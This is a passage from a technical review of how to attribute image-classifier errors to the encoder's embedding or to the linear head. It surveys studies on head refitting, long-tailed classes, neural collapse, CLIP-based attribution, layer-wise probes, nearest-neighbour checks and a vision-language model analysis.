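The result with equally unbalanced data matters most for working out where the errors come from. It suggests that the old head was already about as good as a linear head could be on more data of the same kind, and that its boundary was misplaced only for a different mix of images.

### Rare classes

Having few training photographs for some classes can also skew a boundary. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang, Xie and colleagues studied ImageNet-LT, a cut-down ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training photographs each. They trained a ResNeXt-50 network, froze its encoder, and fitted a new head to the same photographs while drawing every class equally often. The test set had the same number of photographs from each class.

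| Training photographs in the class | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, refitted head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Fewer than 20 | 7.7% | 27.0% |
| All classes | 44.4% | 49.5% |

The original head's weights show what had gone wrong. Leaving out the offset, which made little difference here, the score of class i is

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ

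where θᵢ is the angle between the embedding and that class's row of weights. Kang and colleagues found that classes with more photographs had longer rows. Suppose a common class has a row of length 2 and a rare one has a row of length 1, and an embedding of length 1 makes cosines of 0.5 and 0.8 with them. The common class wins by 1.0 to 0.8, although the embedding points much more nearly in the rare class's direction. If both rows had the same length, the rare class would win.

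Kang and colleagues also tried this repair, dividing each row by a power of its own length. Accuracy rose to 49.4 per cent, almost as much as with a new head, although every row kept its direction and they did no further training. This is strong evidence that the boundary was misplaced. Retraining the encoder along with the head gave only 46.3 per cent, or 48.8 with smaller training steps. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) lists the benefit of readjusting the head among the field's main findings, and *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) builds on that finding.

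Out of 1,000 test photographs, the original head misclassified 556 and the refitted one 505. Refitting reduced the number of errors by only 9 per cent, even though class size had clearly skewed the original head.

### Errors that a new head can't repair

Le and colleagues found a less favourable case in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection appear beside a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. For testing, they added patches to some of the malignant images.

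| Lesion | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, refitted head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| All | 90.12% | 87.43% |

The new head detects many more cancers but makes about 27 more errors per 1,000 images overall. If a false alarm counts as much as a missed cancer, the corrected misses don't meet the definition of boundary errors, though a doctor would probably weigh the two kinds of error differently.

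Part of the difficulty may lie in the embedding. Le and colleagues mapped which regions of the image activated individual entries of the embedding. Some entries responded only to patches or other irrelevant regions, and the new head gave these a weight of zero. But the head kept other entries that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A linear head can change the weight on such an entry but can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the fitting method might be the cause instead.

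The Waterbirds result also depended on a good encoder, and Kirichenko and colleagues had started from one trained on ImageNet. When they instead trained an encoder from scratch on the 4,795 bird images, refitting the head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 to only 53.9 per cent, little better than guessing between two answers, and average accuracy fell from 88.0 to 62.6 per cent. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. When each digit always appeared with the same vehicle in training, even a new head couldn't identify the vehicle accurately, so the embedding was probably at fault.

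### Splitting the error into four parts

A refitted head can also do badly because it had too few photographs to learn from. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate this problem from faults in the embedding. They divide the error of a frozen encoder with a newly fitted head into four parts, which add up to the total:

- **Approximation error** would remain even with the best encoder and head that the chosen designs allow.
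- **Usability error** is the extra error because the head can't make full use of the embedding that the encoder actually learned, even with unlimited data.
- **Probe generalisation error** comes from fitting the head to a limited number of photographs.
- **Encoder generalisation error** comes from training the encoder on a limited number.

The second and fourth parts of the error are due to the embedding, and the third is due to the head. Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders trained without labels. It divides an overall error rate and doesn't attribute the error on each photograph to the embedding or the head. It also doesn't measure how far an ordinary classifier's original head was from the best one.

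The third part can be large. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on the same embeddings with and without the penalty on its weights. Accuracy on the worst group was 92.9 per cent with the penalty and 87.7 per cent without it. Someone who had tried only the head without the penalty would have blamed the embedding for errors that a better-fitted head could correct.

### Neural collapse

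In some networks, a new head may have little to correct. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained classifiers on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued well after the classifiers labelled almost every training image correctly. The embeddings of each class drew together around their average, which the researchers called neural collapse. The head's rows lined up with these averages, and the head came to assign each embedding to the class with the nearest average.

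The last step follows from the geometry. If μᵢ is the average of class i, measured from the centre of all the classes, then

‖h − μᵢ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μᵢ·h + ‖μᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every class. After collapse, the averages all have the same length, so the last term is also the same for every class. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest μᵢ·h, and a head with rows proportional to the averages will choose that average's class.

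If such a network mislabels a test photograph, the photograph's embedding must lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own class. The error then reflects where the encoder put the photograph, so it would be odd to blame a badly placed boundary. But this doesn't by itself make it an embedding error by the definition used here, because if new photographs vary more in some directions than in others, a head fitted to them could give the more variable directions less weight and correct some of the errors.

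Studies disagree on how far collapse extends to new photographs. Hui and colleagues (2022), cited by Hill and colleagues, found it only on training data. Galanti and colleagues (2022), cited in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026), found that it carried over to new images and even new classes when the training set had enough images and classes.

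Collapse may not be common in ordinary training either. Hill and colleagues compared the spread within classes with the spread between them, a ratio that falls to zero under complete collapse. The ratio did not approach zero on any of their four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. However, they list 100,352 numbers per image for ResNet-50, which is the size of the full 7 by 7 grid before averaging over positions. Images of two birds in different parts of the frame could have very different grid values but similar embeddings, so these measurements may understate collapse in the embedding.

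Kang and colleagues' results provide a rough check, because they also tried a head that chooses the nearest class average. If their networks had fully collapsed, switching to this head should have changed accuracy little. The switch raised accuracy from 44.4 to 47.3 per cent on ImageNet-LT, but lowered it from 65.8 to 63.1 per cent for a ResNet-50 on a dataset of 8,142 species.

Compressed embeddings can also limit how well a new head classifies other classes. Chou and colleagues compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet networks. The second version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but where its embeddings were more compressed by their measures, the first version did better on new classes. Such tests fit a new linear head to the new classes, so refitting evidently couldn't make up for what compression had removed.

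### Ordinary ImageNet errors

In most of the successful repairs, researchers had deliberately skewed the training data or chosen data with a known imbalance. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, and its validation photographs resemble its training photographs, so a new head has less imbalance to correct. Hill and colleagues found that a new head gains nothing from equally balanced data, which suggests the same. Average accuracy in their experiments also changed little after refitting.

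ImageNet contains misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that butterflies usually appear with flowers, and the tench, a fish, usually appears in an angler's hands. They fitted heads on an ImageNet encoder to classify images with shuffled backgrounds into nine broad classes. Accuracy improved on other shuffled images but fell slightly on ordinary ones, where the background is a useful clue. Misclassifying a tench photographed without an angler could therefore be a boundary error, but correcting many such errors may introduce as many elsewhere.

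They also refitted a ResNet-50's head for all 1,000 classes, using ImageNet photographs and versions of them in which the texture no longer matched the object. Accuracy on ordinary validation photographs fell from 76.0 to 74.5 per cent, a net loss of 15 correct answers per 1,000. The refit was meant to make the network rely more on shape, so it wasn't a fair test for ordinary boundary errors. A fairer test would fit the new head to ordinary photographs that the encoder wasn't trained on, and report separately how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled. None of these experiments did this for ImageNet, and none used the robust ResNet-152 that supplied most of the faithful reconstructions.

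The existing results suggest that a new linear head would correct only a small net share of ordinary ImageNet errors. This is hard to reconcile with Teterwak and colleagues' conclusion that the decision boundaries are flawed, unless the better boundary they have in mind is curved. A nonlinear head might find such a boundary, but it would then be doing some of the processing meant for the encoder.

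## Assigning individual errors to the encoder or the head

Refitting the head can't show what caused an individual error. To sort errors individually, researchers have compared each embedding with an outside reference. Hu and colleagues, whose network mislabelled the ship, used a second model for this.

### Classifying the embedding with CLIP

Their ResNet-18 classifies photographs from RIVAL10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The second model is CLIP, which embeds captions and photographs in the same space. To classify a photograph with CLIP, they embedded a caption for each class, such as "An image of a truck", and chose the class whose caption embedding was closest in direction to the photograph's. This was correct for 98.79 per cent of the test photographs.

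The captions can't be compared with ResNet-18's embeddings directly, because the two models use different coordinates. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map with an offset, which turns a ResNet-18 embedding h into an estimate of CLIP's embedding of the same photograph:

e = Mh + d

M and d were chosen to minimise the average squared distance between e and CLIP's embedding over the 21,000 training photographs. On the test photographs, the map accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings.

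They then took each of the 163 photographs that ResNet-18 had misclassified and followed three steps:

1. Classify the photograph with CLIP alone, and set it aside if CLIP is wrong.
2. Compute the mapped embedding e and classify it with CLIP's captions.
3. If e gives the right class, attribute the error to the head. Otherwise, attribute it to the encoder.

CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 misclassified photographs. Hu and colleagues attributed 84 of these 145 errors to the head and 61 to the encoder. The ship labelled "dog" counted as a head error because its mapped embedding gave "ship", and the other ship counted as an encoder error because its mapped embedding gave "frog". The head's share of all 163 errors is between 52 and 63 per cent, depending on how the 18 excluded photographs would have divided.

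### The map as a second linear head

This test is closer to refitting the head than it looks. If t is the caption embedding for a class, scaled to length 1, the similarity between t and e is t·e / ‖e‖. The length ‖e‖ is the same for every class, so the predicted class is the one with the largest

t·(Mh + d) = (Mᵀt)·h + t·d

This is a linear head on ResNet-18's own embedding, with Mᵀt as the row of weights and t·d as the offset. A "head error" is therefore an error that one particular alternative linear head corrects. To call it a boundary error, we would also need to know how many of ResNet-18's correct answers this head would turn into errors, which Hu and colleagues don't report.

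Their check with deliberately damaged networks gives a lower limit. They randomised some weights in one part of ResNet-18 and repeated the test on every test photograph that the damaged network got wrong and CLIP got right.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in every convolutional layer | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
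| Residual block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

Damaging the head leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the 101 encoder errors in the third row are photographs whose undamaged embeddings give the wrong class when passed through the map. The original network misclassified at most 61 of them. If Hu and colleagues used the same map throughout, the alternative head would therefore misclassify at least 40 photographs that the original head got right. It would correct 84 errors and introduce at least 40, a net gain of at most 44, or 30 per cent of the 145.

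The first two kinds of damage gave the expected result. The test attributed 91 per cent of errors to the encoder when the encoder was damaged, and 98 per cent to the head when the head was damaged. Hu and colleagues expected damage to residual block 3, a group of convolutional layers, to produce mostly encoder errors when the block was counted as part of the encoder, but the test attributed 72 per cent to the head. Counting the block as part of the head instead did reduce the number of encoder errors, from 1,183 to 438.

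One possible explanation is that the damage shifted the embeddings enough to cause errors with the original head but not with the alternative one. If so, a fault that began in the encoder could still be repaired in the head, so the test would show where a fault can be repaired rather than where it began.

Errors in the map can also have the opposite effect, so that the test attributes an error to the encoder even though another linear head could correct it. The map misses about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, and the missing part could be what separates a ship from a frog. Hu and colleagues also scored the mapped embeddings against captions for concepts such as wheels and ears. For trucks, the scores of encoder errors differed from those of correctly classified images by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.077 for head errors. This supports their sorting only weakly, because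 the scores come from the same map.

Errors where both the encoder and the head are at fault count as encoder errors, so some of the 61 photographs may have needed a better head as well. The method is also useful only where CLIP is reliable. When Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of the photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent.

They also applied the test to adversarial images, made by changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. ResNet-18 misclassified every test photograph after this attack, and the test attributed 93 per cent of the errors to the encoder. The attack targeted the original head, but the alternative head nearly always failed too. The embeddings had evidently moved a long way, which reconstructions of adversarial images don't always show.

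### Errors that an earlier layer gets right

The encoder may also represent an object well at one layer and less well at a later one. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in a 12-layer vision transformer. They froze the encoder and trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. They counted the images that the final probe misclassified but at least one of the 11 earlier probes classified correctly.

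All their recovery rates come from one model, the ViT-B version of DINOv2, on 16 datasets. The rates run from 18 to 76 per cent, but an earlier probe can be right by luck, and there are 11 of them. If each guessed independently among C classes, at least one would be right with probability

g = 1 − (1 − 1/C)¹¹

With ten classes, that is already 69 per cent. If a share r of the errors is truly recoverable and a share g of the rest is recovered by chance, the observed rate is r + (1 − r)g, so r = (observed − g)/(1 − g). Di Salvo and colleagues don't make this correction. The last two columns of the table below apply it to their counts.

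| Dataset | Classes | Final-layer errors | Recovered | Expected from guessing | Recovered beyond guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,971 | 18% | 1% | 17% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 659 | 37% | 5% | 33% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 1,273 | 26% | 5% | 21% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Caltech-101 | 101 | 59 | 58% | 10% | 53% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 2,208 | 36% | 10% | 29% |
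| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 948 | 44% | 10% | 38% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 913 | 39% | 10% | 32% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 385 | 43% | 21% | 28% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 3,519 | 43% | 23% | 26% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 147 | 46% | 26% | 27% |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 268 | 76% | 69% | 24% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 29 | 76% | 69% | 23% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 651 | 69% | 69% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 132 | 67% | 69% | None |
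| PCAM (tissue samples) | 2 | 4,202 | 69% | Nearly 100% | None |

Correcting for luck lowers the highest rates most. PCAM has only two classes, so any earlier probe that disagrees with a wrong final answer must be right. The correction is rough, because real probes don't guess evenly or independently. Luck contributes less than estimated in the table if the probes repeat one another's mistakes, and more if their answers switch between two similar classes, such as two dog breeds. Even the 17 per cent for ImageNet may therefore include a good deal of luck.

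A single earlier layer is also a poor replacement for the last one. On ImageNet, the probe on layer 11 corrects 1,356 of the final probe's errors but gets 10,667 photographs wrong that the final probe gets right. It introduces more errors than it corrects on all 16 datasets.

Di Salvo and colleagues then trained a larger network on all 12 layers at once, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 78.1 to 82.0 per cent. A control network of the same design, trained on the last layer alone, reached 81.7 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement on ImageNet therefore came from a better, nonlinear decision rule on the final embedding. The original probe was probably a weak head, because it compressed its input to 128 numbers before choosing among 1,000 classes. On FGVC-Aircraft, the earlier layers mattered more. Accuracy rose from 72.6 to 75.4 per cent with the larger network on the last layer, and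 to 79.6 per cent with all the layers.

These results may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. DINOv2 learned without class labels, so nothing in its training pushed its last layers to separate these classes.

### Labels of the nearest training photographs

A simpler check is to look at the labels of the training photographs whose embeddings are closest to that of the misclassified image. If most have the image's true label, the encoder has put the image in the right place and the error more likely comes from the head. If most have the wrong label, the error more likely comes from the embedding.

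In deep networks, however, the neighbours' label usually matches the head's prediction. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) compared the two on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 30 nearest training embeddings. For the deepest network tested, they matched on nearly 100 per cent of test images.

They don't report agreement separately for misclassified images, where it could be much lower than it is overall. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 images correctly and agrees with the neighbours on 99. The one disagreement could be on a misclassified image, which would be 20 per cent of the errors.

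Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, compared the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear head on the same frozen embeddings. The nearest-neighbour classifier gave closer neighbours more weight. They also tried a weighted average of the two sets of class probabilities. The table shows their results for encoders trained with labels.

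| Encoder | Neighbours | Linear head | Average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 72.65% | 76.01% | 76.39% |
| Swin-T | 80.06% | 80.98% | 81.23% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.27% | 75.70% | 77.48% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.25% | 79.20% | 80.41% |

For ViT-B/16, the neighbours classified 16 more photographs per 1,000 correctly than the linear head did, so they must have corrected at least 16 of its 243 errors per 1,000, or 6.5 per cent. For ResNet-50, the neighbours did worse than the head, and averaging the two corrected a net 4 of 240 errors per 1,000. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) reports similarly small gains on CIFAR-10, of 0.1 to 1 percentage point. None of these studies counts how many misclassified images have neighbours with the true label, so the share of errors that this check would assign to the boundary is still unknown.

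The result for one image can also depend on which layer is examined. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a handwritten 9 that a small network misclassified. Its nearest neighbours were all nines at one hidden layer, but a mixture of nines and fives at the next. The 9 was also five times as far from its neighbours there as a correctly classified 8 was from its own.

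Neighbours can reveal a faulty label too. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) shows two STL-10 test photographs whose recorded labels are clearly wrong, although their nearest training photographs are labelled correctly. Other images are ambiguous, such as one of a bird with a ship in the background. Anyone who trusted the recorded labels would count the two mislabelled photographs as embedding errors, even though the encoder had placed them correctly.

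### Answers that a language model encodes but doesn't give

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) extends the question to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Zhang tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In the version Zhang used, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside something in the picture. Zhang analysed the first 200 wrong answers from each model.

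An ordinary classifier computes its label from one embedding with one linear layer. These models instead combine image features with the words of the question over 28 or 32 layers before scoring every possible next word. Most of those layers both refine the representation and help compute the answer, so there is no obvious boundary between encoder and head. The models may also favor "yes" or "no" regardless of what the picture shows.

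Zhang applied the model's final scoring step to the middle layers, as if no further layers followed. If the correct answer came first in any layer within a chosen range, Zhang counted it as encoded. Each error then falls into one of three categories:

- **Prior-override:** the model gave the wrong answer that it tends to give by default, which Zhang takes to be "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two.
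- **Encoded-but-disconnected:** the wrong answer went against the default, and a middle layer had encoded the correct one.
- **Perception failure:** the wrong answer went against the default, and no middle layer had encoded the correct one.

| Model | Prior-override | Encoded-but-disconnected | Perception failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 52 (26%) | 148 (74%) | 0 |
| Qwen | 158 (79%) | 18 (9%) | 24 (12%) |
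| InternVL3 | 84 (42%) | 16 (8%) | 100 (50%) |

LLaVA and Qwen made similar errors. LLaVA wrongly answered "no" 148 times and Qwen 158 times, but these errors fall into different categories because Zhang assigned the two models different defaults. If LLaVA's default were "no", all 148 would count as prior-override. Three quarters of LLaVA's errors were "no" answers, which is odd for a model said to favour "yes".

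The word "encoded" may claim too much as well. When a model wrongly answered "no", a middle layer favoured "yes" in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. When a model wrongly answered "yes", a middle layer favoured "no" in fewer than 5 per cent. This is what we would see if the middle layers favoured "yes" regardless of the picture. (The 5 per cent figure doesn't fit Qwen's category counts, in which 18 of 42 such errors are encoded, so the pattern is clearest for LLaVA.)

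The shares also depend on the range of layers included. In a run with a different range, InternVL3 had 56 encoded-but-disconnected errors instead of 16, and 55 perception failures instead of 100.

Zhang tested whether the encoded answer affects the final one by replacing the internal state at a middle layer with the state from another question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected at most 1 in 50 errors at any layer and position, and Zhang concludes that the encoded answer has no causal effect on the final one. But the other question always had the opposite correct answer. If the model had wrongly said "no", the replacement came from a question to which it had rightly said "no". A state that fully controlled the answer would produce "no" again, so the low correction rate doesn't show that the encoded answer is unused.

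In another experiment, Zhang added a middle layer's scores to LLaVA's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors and none of 51 prior-override errors. It also corrected 6 of 7 perception failures, for which the correct answer was supposedly missing from the middle layers. A general push towards "yes" would explain all three results, since "no" was the correct answer only for the prior-override errors.

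As a further control, Zhang trained a simple classifier to predict an error's category from scores at several layers. Its accuracy was 82.5 per cent for LLaVA. For Qwen it was 68.0 per cent, lower than the 79 per cent achieved by always choosing the largest category.

### Different verdicts on the same image

These tests can disagree even when they use the same encoder and embedding. The first cat in the two-number example, with the embedding (0.8, 0.3), is a boundary error. Yet the closest of the other four animals is dog C, at a distance of 0.64, while the second cat is 0.85 away. Someone who checked only the nearest neighbour would blame the embedding. That conclusion would probably change with more typical cats in the training set, so the neighbour check is least reliable for rare or unusual images.

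The neighbour check also gives equal weight to every direction in the embedding, including those that encode the background. A ship photographed beside a beach might have dogs on beaches as its nearest neighbours, while a linear head or a comparison with CLIP's captions could still identify the ship from its hull. A decoder might also reconstruct the ship from details that a linear head can't use.

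The assignment depends just as much on where researchers place the cut between encoder and head. If layer 11 gives the right class and layer 12 doesn't, the error belongs to the encoder under the usual division, but to the head if the head includes layer 12. The handwritten 9 would change categories in the same way.

The percentages therefore measure different quantities. Even the net limit of 30 per cent from the CLIP test is far above the few per cent that neighbours correct on ImageNet, but part of the gap may come from how Hu and colleagues built their classifier. They took an encoder trained on all of ImageNet and trained only a new head on the ten RIVAL10 classes. The encoder had learned many distinctions that the new head was never trained to use, which allows more head errors than in a network whose encoder and head learned the same classes together.
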